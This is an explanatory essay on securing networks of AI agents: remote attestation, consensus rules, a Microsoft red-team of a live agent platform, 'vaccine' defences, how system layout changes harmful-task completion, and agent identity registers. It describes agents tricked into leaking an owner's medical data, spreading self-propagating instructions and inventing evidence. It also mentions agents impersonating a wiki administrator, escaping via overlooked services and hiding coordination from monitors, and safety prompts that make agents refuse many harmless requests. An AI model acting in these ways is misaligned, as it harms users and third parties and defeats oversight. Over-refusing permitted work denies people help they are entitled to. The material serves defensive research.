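A manufacturer can use remote attestation to check what software a supplier's AI agent is running before sending it anything confidential. The agent runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area in which a processor keeps code and data away from the rest of the machine and from its operator. Running AI this way is called confidential computing. When the agent starts, the processor computes a short fingerprint of its software. The manufacturer sends a random number, and the processor returns it with the fingerprint, signed with a key that only genuine hardware has. The random number shows that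 the reply is new, not a recording. The manufacturer then checks the fingerprint against a list of versions it accepts before sending confidential data.

If the attacker had replaced the supplier's agent with its own program, this check would fail and the purchasing agent would reject the message. Some check of this kind is needed. Forough and colleagues describe Omega, a protected environment for agents, whose evaluation found that tool servers were trivially easy to impersonate without attestation.

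But attestation proves only what is running, not that it is benign. In the example, the attacker hijacked the supplier's genuine agent with a planted instruction, so the fingerprint would be correct and the message would arrive with valid proof. Forough and colleagues point out that a model whose weights were poisoned during training will also pass the check, as will an agent with badly chosen goals. A chain of agents is harder still, because proof of the software at every step doesn't show that the user originally authorised the final action.

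Attestation mainly protects against people who control the machines, such as a dishonest cloud operator, but it also gives some protection against other customers on the same hardware. Those customers are a realistic threat, since a flaw called LeftoverLocals let one customer's program reconstruct another's conversation with a model from data left in shared graphics memory.

This protection slows processing only modestly. In tests that Forough and colleagues cite, protected graphics processors handled 4 to 8 per cent less work. Protecting only part of a model can reduce the slowdown, but a flaw in one widely used shortcut let attackers recover the hidden weights of a model with 8 billion parameters in about six minutes. In a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, 18 per cent of organisations used confidential computing in production and another 57 per cent were testing it. Those figures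 cover all kinds of software, and attestation between AI agents is probably much rarer.

Attestation also conflicts with concealment. A purchasing agent that proves which software it runs gives its partners the information an attacker needs to practise on a copy. The manufacturer could ask a third party to confirm that the software is on an approved list without naming it, but both sides would have to trust that third party. Even if attestation and encryption protect the content of messages, an observer may still see which agents communicate and when.

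### Asking several peers

None of these checks can catch a lie if it is in a valid format and the sender has proven its identity. The manufacturer can still compare the claim with other peers' answers, for instance by asking several agents to estimate a fair price for cardboard.

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, studied systems in which a manager gives the same task to several agents and combines their answers. Their attack generated false answers, tried them on a copy of the system, and improved them using the results. It succeeded in up to 100 per cent of cases against existing ways of combining answers. They then designed SecMAS, a rule that converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It measures how similar each answer is to the others and selects the one that best matches a large enough number of them. The rule resisted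 every attack in their tests, including attacks designed to defeat it.

SecMAS depends on most of the agents being honest, because honest answers should then resemble each other more than they resemble the false ones. If a shared weakness misleads most of the agents, as with the three checkers, the rule will select their mistake. An attacker can also create a false majority if registering new agents is free.

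### Attacks on a live network of agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each working for a person, posted in forums, sent private messages and traded with each other. The researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names, which wrote separately to a victim about the same fictitious audit, each naming the other two as independent witnesses. Some agents refused, including one that wrote that "a chorus is not a credential", but many checked with those witnesses and then complied. One listed five of its private contacts and summarised its conversations with them, and another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions.

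Proof of identity could prevent this attack if the platform linked every agent to a verified owner and showed when several agents had the same owner. It would not help if the attacker hijacked three agents that belonged to different people.

In another test, the attacker reached its target only through an intermediary agent, which it told to act as the target's "onboarding buddy" and report back. The intermediary wrote its own friendly questions, and over five messages the target revealed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and disability arrangements. These messages contained none of the attacker's wording, so a filter that looked for hostile text would have found nothing. A permission that let medical information go only to named recipients would have blocked the leak, regardless of how the intermediary worded its questions.

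The researchers also sent one agent a message, presented as a relay game, with instructions to hand over its owner's private wallet data and pass the instructions on. The message reached all six agents in the test group and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents ran out of permitted actions. It used over 100 model calls, which the victims' owners would have had to pay for. In a fourth test, the attacker persuaded one agent to post a false accusation against another. The post received 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the comments contained invented evidence. The agent that posted the accusation wrote 108 of the comments.

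Microsoft Research recommends limits on how many times a message can be passed on and how quickly. A limit of two steps would have ended the relay game after a few agents, as long as ordinary software counted the steps. It would have worked less well against the onboarding attack, because the intermediary wrote a new message, which would have reset the count. The platform already made agents wait 30 minutes between posts and restricted the tools of those with a bad reputation, but neither measure prevented the attacks.

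Contact also helped the agents defend themselves. One agent wrote a statement about privacy that became a top post, and others later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Isolated agents could not have learned from each other this way. These were individual cases, however. The tests show what can go wrong, but the researchers don't report how often each attack succeeded or compare the platform with one that had stronger controls.

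### Vaccines and the security tax

An owner can try to produce this kind of resistance on purpose. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker took over one agent and used it to send malicious instructions that could spread from agent to agent. The researchers tested two "vaccines", false memories of having safely handled a malicious message. An agent's memory is text that the model reads before it acts, so an invented example can guide it much as a real one would. The researchers also tested two instructions that told the agents to be careful.

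They measured how well the laboratory resisted the attack and how often the agents accepted harmless requests:

| Defence | Robustness | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Two vaccines | 83.3% and 90.0% | About 87% |
| Two safety instructions | 87.2% and 87.8% | 52.3% and 60.7% |

The better vaccine reduced the shortfall in robustness from 23.3 points to 10 without making the agents noticeably less cooperative. The safety instructions were somewhat less effective and made the agents refuse many more harmless requests. If a job needs three agents in a row to accept a request, and they decide independently, it succeeds 66 per cent of the time when each agent accepts 87.1 per cent of requests, but only 14 per cent of the time when each accepts 52.3 per cent.

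The "security tax" in the title is this loss of cooperation. In Peigné and colleagues' experiment, the safety instructions caused it and the vaccines did not. The experiment did not test a gateway or a monitor. It is therefore good evidence against telling agents to be suspicious in general, but weak evidence about how much filtering their messages would reduce cooperation. The study's abstract says more broadly that the defences tend to reduce collaboration. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) goes beyond these results and describes the tax as a trade-off in which stronger coordination controls and monitoring impair collaboration.

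The results come from one simulated workplace and models from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents. Excessive caution is still a problem, though. *AgentAntibody* (2026) cites a test with open-ended tasks, some of which required agents to follow helpful instructions from third parties. Nearly all the defences tested were either insecure or severely over-cautious.

Later researchers have extended the idea of vaccination. AgentAntibody keeps a library of defensive rules, which it updates as the agent works. In one version, three experienced users of AI agents wrote the first rules from common security knowledge, without having seen the attacks. *Cowpox* (2025) describes a cure that spreads between agents as the infection does. In one simulated case, an agent caught an infection from a doctored picture in round 3 and was passing it on by round 4. It recovered only in round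 25, when it met an agent that carried the cure. Cutting all contact between the agents would have stopped the cure as well as the infection.

A vaccine works only against the kind of attack it was made for. According to *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026), a vaccine against attacks on an agent's reasoning is ineffective against an attack through the agent's tools. The manufacturer might vaccinate its purchasing agents against suspicious messages and still lose money to an add-on with a poisoned description.

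### How the layout of a system affects its security

Restricting what agents tell each other can also make them less safe. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared how 13 designs handled harmful requests in web browsing, programming and desktop computer use. The attacker was the user, and none of the agents was hostile.

They tried three ways of connecting four specialised agents. In a star, a coordinator gives each specialist its instructions. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a mesh, all the agents can write to each other. With GPT-4o, an older model, the designs produced these results:

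| Design | Harmful browsing tasks completed | Ordinary browsing tasks completed | Harmful programming tasks completed | Ordinary programming tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0% | 92.9% | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| Star | 31.0% | 97.6% | 17.5% | 48.0% |
| Chain | 16.0% | 95.2% | 42.5% | 56.0% |
| Mesh | 7.0% | 81.0% | 20.6% | 54.0% |

A star with only two specialists completed 38 per cent of the harmful browsing tasks, 3.8 times as many as the single agent. According to Hagag and colleagues, this was because each specialist received only a small step, such as clicking a button, and had no reason to refuse it. In the mesh, every agent saw the whole request, and the system refused 78 per cent of the harmful tasks at the planning stage, compared with 45 per cent in the star.

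The programming chain failed for a similar reason. Its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the code in turn, and once a harmful request had passed the designer, it looked like an ordinary specification.

Specialisation did not always make matters worse. A system with a coordinator and a single agent to carry out its plan completed 5 per cent of the harmful browsing tasks, half as many as one agent alone. When agents could see each other's complete history, security improved in one of six comparisons, worsened in two and showed no clear change in three.

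Hagag and colleagues stress that the more dangerous designs were also better at ordinary browsing, so a normal performance test would not reveal the problem. But the difference in ordinary browsing, 92.9 against 97.6 per cent, is only two tasks out of 42. The increase in harmful tasks from 10 to 31 out of 100 is much stronger evidence. The desktop results are less informative, because there were only 44 harmful tasks and GPT-4o completed hardly any of the ordinary ones.

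Models with strong safety training did much better. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of the harmful browsing tasks in any design, and none of the harmful programming tasks. Qwen3-VL, whose safety training Hagag and colleagues consider weaker, completed 9 per cent of the harmful browsing tasks when working alone and 40 per cent in a star layout with two specialists. A poor layout is therefore less dangerous when the agents run on a model with strong safety training, although even such models became somewhat more vulnerable in some desktop designs.

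The study suggests a weakness in all defences that give each agent as little information as possible, although it did not test gateways, fixed formats or hostile peers. If the manufacturer's payment agent receives only an amount and an account number, it can't notice that the order makes no sense. The manufacturer could restore some of the context without letting in free text by adding a field to the form for the purpose of the payment, chosen from a fixed list.

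### How large should a group be?

The owner also has to decide how many agents to put in contact. A simple calculation illustrates the tradeoff between the benefit and the danger. All of its inputs are invented, so its result isn't a recommendation.

Suppose each agent in a group of g agents gains log₂(g) units of value from working with the others, so each doubling of the group adds one unit. Each agent has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, independently of the rest. If any member is compromised, every agent loses 20 units. The chance that at least one member is compromised is 1 − 0.99^g, so the expected net value for each agent is log₂(g) − 20(1 − 0.99^g).

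| Agents in the group | Gain | Chance of a compromised member | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.0% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.9% | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 3 | 7.7% | 1.55 | 1.45 |
| 16 | 4 | 14.9% | 2.97 | 1.03 |
| 32 | 5 | 27.5% | 5.50 | −0.50 |

The best group size is eight, but the exact number matters little, since any group of six to ten agents has a net value of at least 1.4. Complete isolation is a poor choice here because an agent on its own can still be compromised and gains nothing to offset that risk. Agents in a group of 32 would be worse off than if each worked alone.

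The best group size depends heavily on how much each agent loses in a compromise. If the loss were 5 units instead of 20, the best group would have about 45 members. If it were 100, no group size would give a positive value, and the manufacturer would do better to keep agents out of that kind of work.

A filter can make larger groups worthwhile. If it halved each agent's chance of being compromised and did not affect cooperation, the best group would grow to 16 agents and the net value to about 2.5. But if the filter also made agents refuse so many harmless requests that they kept only 60 per cent of the gain from working together, the best value would be about 1.0, less than the 1.45 the manufacturer could have had with no filter. Acceptance of such requests fell to about 60 per cent of its original level under the harsher of Peigné and colleagues' safety instructions.

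The calculation also assumes that agents fail independently, but copies of one model often don't. If a single attack compromised either all forty purchasing agents or none, the risk to each agent would be 1 per cent in a group of any size. Dividing them into groups would then reduce cooperation without protecting any of them. The real agents are probably somewhere between these cases, because they share the same weights but deal with different suppliers.

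## The case for keeping AI systems apart, and the objections

The best group size depends on how much an owner gains from contact and how much it loses in a compromise. The same quantities decide whether it should hide or isolate a system at all. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A hostile AI needs a path to its target.
2. The owner can find the paths and close them.
3. Hiding and isolating a system cost the attacker more than they cost the defender.
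4. The cooperation that the owner gives up is worth less than the harm it avoids.

The premises can hold for one AI system and fail for another. For example, they might hold for an AI that works on a manufacturer's unreleased designs but not for one that handles the manufacturer's purchasing.

### A hostile AI needs a path

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, describes three abilities that are dangerous in combination. An attacker is much more likely to steal private data through an agent that can read the data, reads text from untrusted sources and can send messages out. Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta", and one proposed rule is that no agent should have all three abilities at once.

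The purchasing agent has all three, because it knows the highest price the manufacturer will pay, reads suppliers' messages and answers them. The manufacturer could move the price limit into separate software that only approves or rejects a proposed order. A hijacked agent could no longer read the limit, but it could work it out by proposing orders at different prices and seeing which are approved. If the limit is a whole number of cents between 1 and 100, seven proposals are enough, so the software also has to restrict how many orders the agent can propose.

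One objection to the first premise is that AI systems can fail together even when no path connects them. Copies of one model make the same mistakes without exchanging messages, and a model can be hostile from the start because of its training. A defender of the premise can reply that training data and weights are paths too. That is reasonable, but a company can't close those paths by disconnecting a model it has already installed. Counting them as paths therefore answers the objection to the first premise but makes the second premise harder to defend.

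### The owner can find and close the paths

OpenAI twice overlooked a supporting service that its agents could use to get out, so even an expert owner may fail to list every path. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues raise a more general objection, arguing that agents can hide their coordination in messages that look exactly like harmless ones, even to an observer who sees every message. If so, an owner can examine a path and still not know that a hostile AI is using it.

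Even if an owner removes every direct connection between two AI systems, an employee who answers e-mails from both can still link them. Moody (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, describes a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people. The agents that posted on the German wiki also imitated one of its administrators by creating an account whose name replaced a Latin "e" with an almost identical Cyrillic letter.

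The best reply is that the owner can forbid all connections and then permit the few that the agent needs, which doesn't require a complete list. This approach is known as default-deny, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues themselves want it built into systems of agents from the start. The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends fixed limits on tools and actions that hold whatever text an agent reads.

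This reply weakens the second premise to the claim that an owner can close enough paths to prevent the harm it fears most. That claim is plausible for the theft of a large file, because sending the file through the narrow channels that remain would take years. It is much less plausible for a hijacking, which needs only one message that the owner has chosen to let in.

### Isolation costs the attacker more

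AI weakens the usual reason for believing the third premise, which is that an owner writes a firewall rule once, while every attacker has to find a way round it. Attackers can now use AI to search for a way round with little effort, as Guan and colleagues showed with their worm. Meanwhile, the defender who stays isolated keeps getting patches late and missing offers. The Frontier Model Forum adds that an agent that receives permission for one task at a time is less useful for recurring work, such as updating a calendar every day.

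However, a measure can be worth buying even if it costs the defender more than it costs the attacker, as long as it costs less than the damage it prevents. Suppose that hijacking the purchasing agent would cost an attacker $5,000, earn the attacker $20,000 and do $200,000 of damage to the manufacturer. A measure that raises the attacker's cost to $25,000 makes the attack unprofitable. If the measure costs the manufacturer $30,000, the third premise is false, because the measure adds only $20,000 to the attacker's costs. The manufacturer should still buy it, because $30,000 is far less than the $200,000 of damage the attack would do.

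A second measure might cost the manufacturer $1,000 and add $10,000 to the attacker's costs. The third premise is then true, but an attacker would still make $5,000, so the measure won't deter one who wants money. An owner should ask whether an attack would still be profitable, and compare the cost of a measure with the damage it prevents.

Some attackers don't weigh effort against gains in this way. OpenAI's agents put a great deal of work into attacking Hugging Face, although nothing they did there could earn them extra marks. Making an attack harder will stop such an attacker only if it runs out of time or computing power.

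### Collective defence

The fourth premise compares the value of cooperation with the harm it can cause. Part of that value is that cooperating systems can defend each other. An isolated system gets no warning when an attacker hits a similar one elsewhere. It also can't ask a peer to check a suspicious claim, or combine its evidence with that of others when each has seen only a small part of an attack.

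Sharing warnings can greatly reduce the number of attacks that go unnoticed. Suppose an attacker tries the same attack on 100 companies in turn, and each has a 10 per cent chance of noticing it. If the companies don't warn each other, about 90 attempts go unnoticed. If the first company to notice warns the rest immediately and they all block the attack, the average falls to about nine.

The best reply to this objection is that the companies can warn each other without connecting their AI systems. A security officer at one company can describe the attack to staff at another, who then add a rule to their filter. The manufacturer could keep its agents isolated and still benefit from such warnings.

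The drawback is the delay before the companies act on the warning. If the attacker makes another 50 attempts in that time, about 54 go unnoticed instead of nine. If it attacks all 100 companies at once, the warning comes too late to help any of them. Defensive AI systems could exchange warnings faster, but a hostile system could then send false ones, for instance to make manufacturers block an honest supplier.

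### Who shares warnings about AI

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three rivals share information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by training other models on their answers. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. US officials have estimated that such copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. That gives these companies a strong commercial reason to cooperate against copying, but they have less reason to tell competitors about failures of their own agents.

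Gold Eagle is the US government's scheme for sharing information about software flaws. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, describes it as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. AI companies, utilities and banks use it to avoid duplicating each other's work in finding and repairing flaws. The AI companies include makers of open-source models, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

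According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, the working tool checks incoming reports and removes duplicates before CISA handles them. This helps companies fix weaknesses before an attacker finds them, but it is not a warning that a hostile agent is currently attacking suppliers. Companies join voluntarily, and Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises them to consider how the scheme deals with liability and confidentiality.

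The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) comes closer to what collective defence needs. More than 120 technology organisations in an alliance led by the chipmaker Nvidia proposed it on 4 August 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Under the draft, members would report AI incidents and near misses in confidence and promptly notify any organisation affected. SAFE could then publish tests and detection rules for others to use. In September, the alliance joined the Linux Foundation (2026), which supports open-source projects.

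Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that existing systems for reporting flaws don't suit AI agents. When an agent uses access it shouldn't have had, there may be no faulty software to repair and no fixed pattern for others to look for. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. But if such behaviour has no fixed pattern, one company's warning will help others less than it does in the example of the 100 companies.

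In late August, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter calling for a collective response to AI cyber threats. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the signatories asked governments to share intelligence, and asked AI developers to give defenders funding, training and access to models. The letter doesn't specify how much funding.

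Developers don't always warn others promptly. Addresses registered to OpenAI first visited the German wiki in late June, but the story about the agents there didn't come out until early September, so the owners of other small websites went all summer without knowing to look for similar posts. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the agents for many months before the public did, which is probably too strong given these dates.

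### Hidden from the owner too

If nobody outside a company can find an AI system, the company's own staff may not be able to find it either. Meghan Hollis, the Gartner analyst, told IT Brew that security tools should be able to discover every agent in a company at any time. Ben Beath of Avanade, which provides services for Microsoft products, doesn't let an agent go live without a named person to contact if it breaks. He says the question of whom to contact often has no real answer.

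Suppose an employee sets up a 41st purchasing agent on a private server, tells nobody and then leaves. If an infection spreads among the manufacturer's agents, staff will quarantine and clean the forty they know about. The 41st may carry the infection too, and reinfect the others as soon as staff reconnect them.

The owner can avoid this by keeping a complete internal list and revealing nothing to outsiders, but that doesn't help regulators or victims, who are outsiders too. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, argue that no preventive measure catches everything, so some victims will always need to trace a harmful action to a person or company that a court can hold responsible. Watching what an agent does isn't enough, because someone can see everything an anonymous agent does and still have nobody to sue. A supplier cheated by a hidden purchasing agent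 would face this problem.

They also admit that the person an agent is traced to may not be the one responsible. For example, a fraudster could pay somebody else to register it.

### Identifiers and registers in 2026

Several proposals would give agents something like a company registration. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Kolt's survey of identifiers that show when an AI agent has taken part in an activity. It also describes Werbach's proposal for levels of registration modelled on company law. The most basic level would give each agent a unique identifier. The paper's own scheme would link every agent to a legal person and to the documents that define the agent's authority.

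The European Union's register of AI systems records only that a system exists and who provides it. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that the register leaves out agents whose uses aren't on the AI Act's high-risk list. These are probably the majority, and would probably include an agent that buys screws.

Early in 2026, the US agency NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, and research on the agents' security and identity is one of its priorities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) was still asking the public how a company might identify its agents, and it drew more than 600 responses.

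In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that every agent should have its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched the agent. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't meet all ten principles, and plans to publish a practical guide.

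Other parts of the US government are at a similar stage. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that the intelligence official Doug Cossa wanted these IDs, but that federal agencies didn't yet have a unified system for them.

AI agents are harder to identify than people because they can be copied. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that nobody can guarantee that an instance is unique without tying its identity to particular hardware. A credential, like attestation, also can't guarantee how an agent will behave. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale. The later NIST principles define the goal more clearly, but don't change that judgement much.

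### A register as a list of targets

A public register could show an attacker which companies use AI agents. If it also gave each agent's address and model, the attacker could skip most of its preparation and start practising attacks on a copy of the model.

How much a public listing helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could already find out. An agent that publishes an Agent Card to attract business has already made most of this information public. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five ways of listing agents, including a central registry and separately published Agent Cards. Publishing the cards separately leaves no single list to steal, but an AI attacker can easily collect them. By contrast, a public entry for an AI system in a power station's control room would give an attacker new information without helping any honest customer.

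A register also doesn't need to contain everything that would help an attacker. To hold an owner responsible, a court needs to know which company is behind an identifier, but it doesn't need the agent's address, and it can ask for the model and its settings after an incident. A register of only names and identifiers would still show who uses AI agents, but it would help little in attacking them.

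### Telling only a trusted body

An owner could instead disclose its hidden systems only to a body that keeps the details secret. The nearest existing design is China's identity system for AI agents. He et al., whose organisations built or run parts of it, describe an arrangement in which no single agency can identify an agent's owner.

The Ministry of Public Security verifies the owner's identity but doesn't know which agents the owner has. The State Information Center knows which agents belong to a pseudonym, but not whose pseudonym it is. A business that deals with the agent gets neither piece of information. To identify the owner, a legal authority has to obtain information from both agencies.

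The separation relies on an organisational rule and is not mathematically guaranteed. He and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to compel both agencies can identify anyone, although doing so leaves records at both. Their paper appeared before the public launch, scheduled for the third quarter of 2026, and does not measure the system's performance.

This system hides who owns each agent, but the agent has an easily remembered address, so an attacker that comes across the address can still send it a prompt injection. Splitting the information would still suit a confidential register of hidden systems, though. One body could hold the companies' names and another the technical details, both filed under the same random reference numbers. If each body had a 5 per cent yearly chance of a break-in, and the break-ins were independent, the chance of a thief getting both halves in the same year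 would be 0.25 per cent. That chance would be much higher if both bodies used the same software or contractor.

The trusted body also has to be useful and open to scrutiny. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that experts worry a new US group on AI security could struggle in its work with infrastructure operators because it doesn't include CISA. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House also decided not to publish its framework for evaluating the most advanced AI. Such secrecy may keep developers from preparing for the tests, but it also keeps outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good.

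### Hiding or making contact

A calculation with invented values can weigh the benefits of contact against its dangers. An agent gains 1 by staying hidden, gains 4 from contact with a friendly peer, and loses 10 from contact with a hostile one. If a share h of peers is hostile, contact is worth 4(1 − h) − 10h on average, or 4 − 14h. This is more than 1 if h is below 3/14, so contact is better than hiding if fewer than about 21 per cent of peers are hostile.

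If a check exposes 80 per cent of hostile peers before contact, the agent can stay hidden from them and still gain 1. The average result with a hostile peer then improves from −10 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2. The average result of contact across all peers becomes 4(1 − h) − 1.2h, or 4 − 5.2h. This exceeds the 1 gained by staying hidden if fewer than about 58 per cent of peers are hostile, so a good check can make contact the better choice even where hostile peers are common.

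Other assumptions also move the threshold:

| Assumption | Contact pays if the hostile share is below |
|---|---|
| No check | 21% |
| A check exposes 80% of hostile peers | 58% |
| The same check also turns away 40% of friendly peers | 45% |
| The same check turns away no friendly peers, but reveals the agent to the hostile peers it exposes, so hiding from them yields 0 | 50% |
| No check, and a hidden agent has a 10% chance that an attacker finds it anyway and costs it 10 | 29% |
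| No check, and a hostile peer costs 100 instead of 10 | 3% |

The last row shows why the same owner might let its purchasing agent deal with outsiders but isolate the AI that runs its presses. If one hostile peer could cause a disaster, even a very small share of hostile peers is enough to rule out contact.

Hostile agents may make up a much larger share of the peers an agent meets than of all agents. If 5 per cent of agents are hostile but each sends ten times as many requests as a friendly one, about 34 per cent of incoming requests come from hostile agents. At the original values, the manufacturer's agent would benefit from contacting suppliers it picked at random, but not from answering every agent that wrote to it.

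Repeated dealings strengthen the case for contact. If a hostile peer reveals itself in the first of n dealings and the agent then hides again, the threshold is 3n/(3n + 11). For five dealings that is 58 per cent, the same as with the check. But the agent may not be able to hide again from an attacker that has already found it. A patient attacker could also behave well until an unusually large order came along.

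A friendly peer can also turn hostile later, for example if an attacker hijacks it. If the chance of this is 2 per cent in each dealing, the chance that it happens within 50 dealings is 64 per cent. If the manufacturer loses 10 from the betrayal and then breaks off contact, contact is still worth about 136 in total, compared with 50 for hiding. Hiding is better only if the manufacturer loses more than about 146. A loss that large could occur if the manufacturer gave a trusted supplier's agent more and more access over the years, so the manufacturer should keep limiting what even its oldest partners can do.

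### Security for whole networks

The calculation counts only one owner's gains and losses. If a hijacked purchasing agent did another 10 units of damage to other companies, contact without a check would produce a net benefit overall only if fewer than 12.5 per cent of peers were hostile. But a friendly peer also gains from contact. If it gains 3 units, the same as the manufacturer's gain over hiding, the threshold rises again to about 22 per cent. The two corrections nearly cancel out with these numbers, but an individual owner has little reason to consider either.

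Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that this kind of problem needs its own field of research, which they call multi-agent security. They think securing each agent separately can't be enough, because safe agents can combine into an unsafe system. They want researchers to work on the whole network, including the rules by which agents communicate, ways to trace where information came from, and the people and institutions that use the agents. They acknowledge that many of these threats are not yet common in practice, but argue that researchers should design defences while agents' communication systems are still changing, instead of repairing those systems after an attack.

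The Frontier Model Forum also spreads the responsibility, but it puts more emphasis on what each participant can do now. For example, developers can train models to resist planted instructions, companies that run agents can restrict the agents' access, and users can decide which permissions to grant.

Supporters of isolation answer that an owner can disconnect its own system today without waiting for anyone else. Erik Vaughan makes this point about power grids and waterworks, where it is strongest. Isolation can also be part of a design for a whole group of systems, as in Drexler's proposal to keep oracles apart so that they can't support each other's lies. The two approaches conflict mainly over agents that have to deal with strangers. The manufacturer can decide by itself how much its purchasing agent may read and spend, but it can't make its suppliers' agents prove who owns them or report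 that someone has hijacked them. Those protections require rules that the suppliers also accept.
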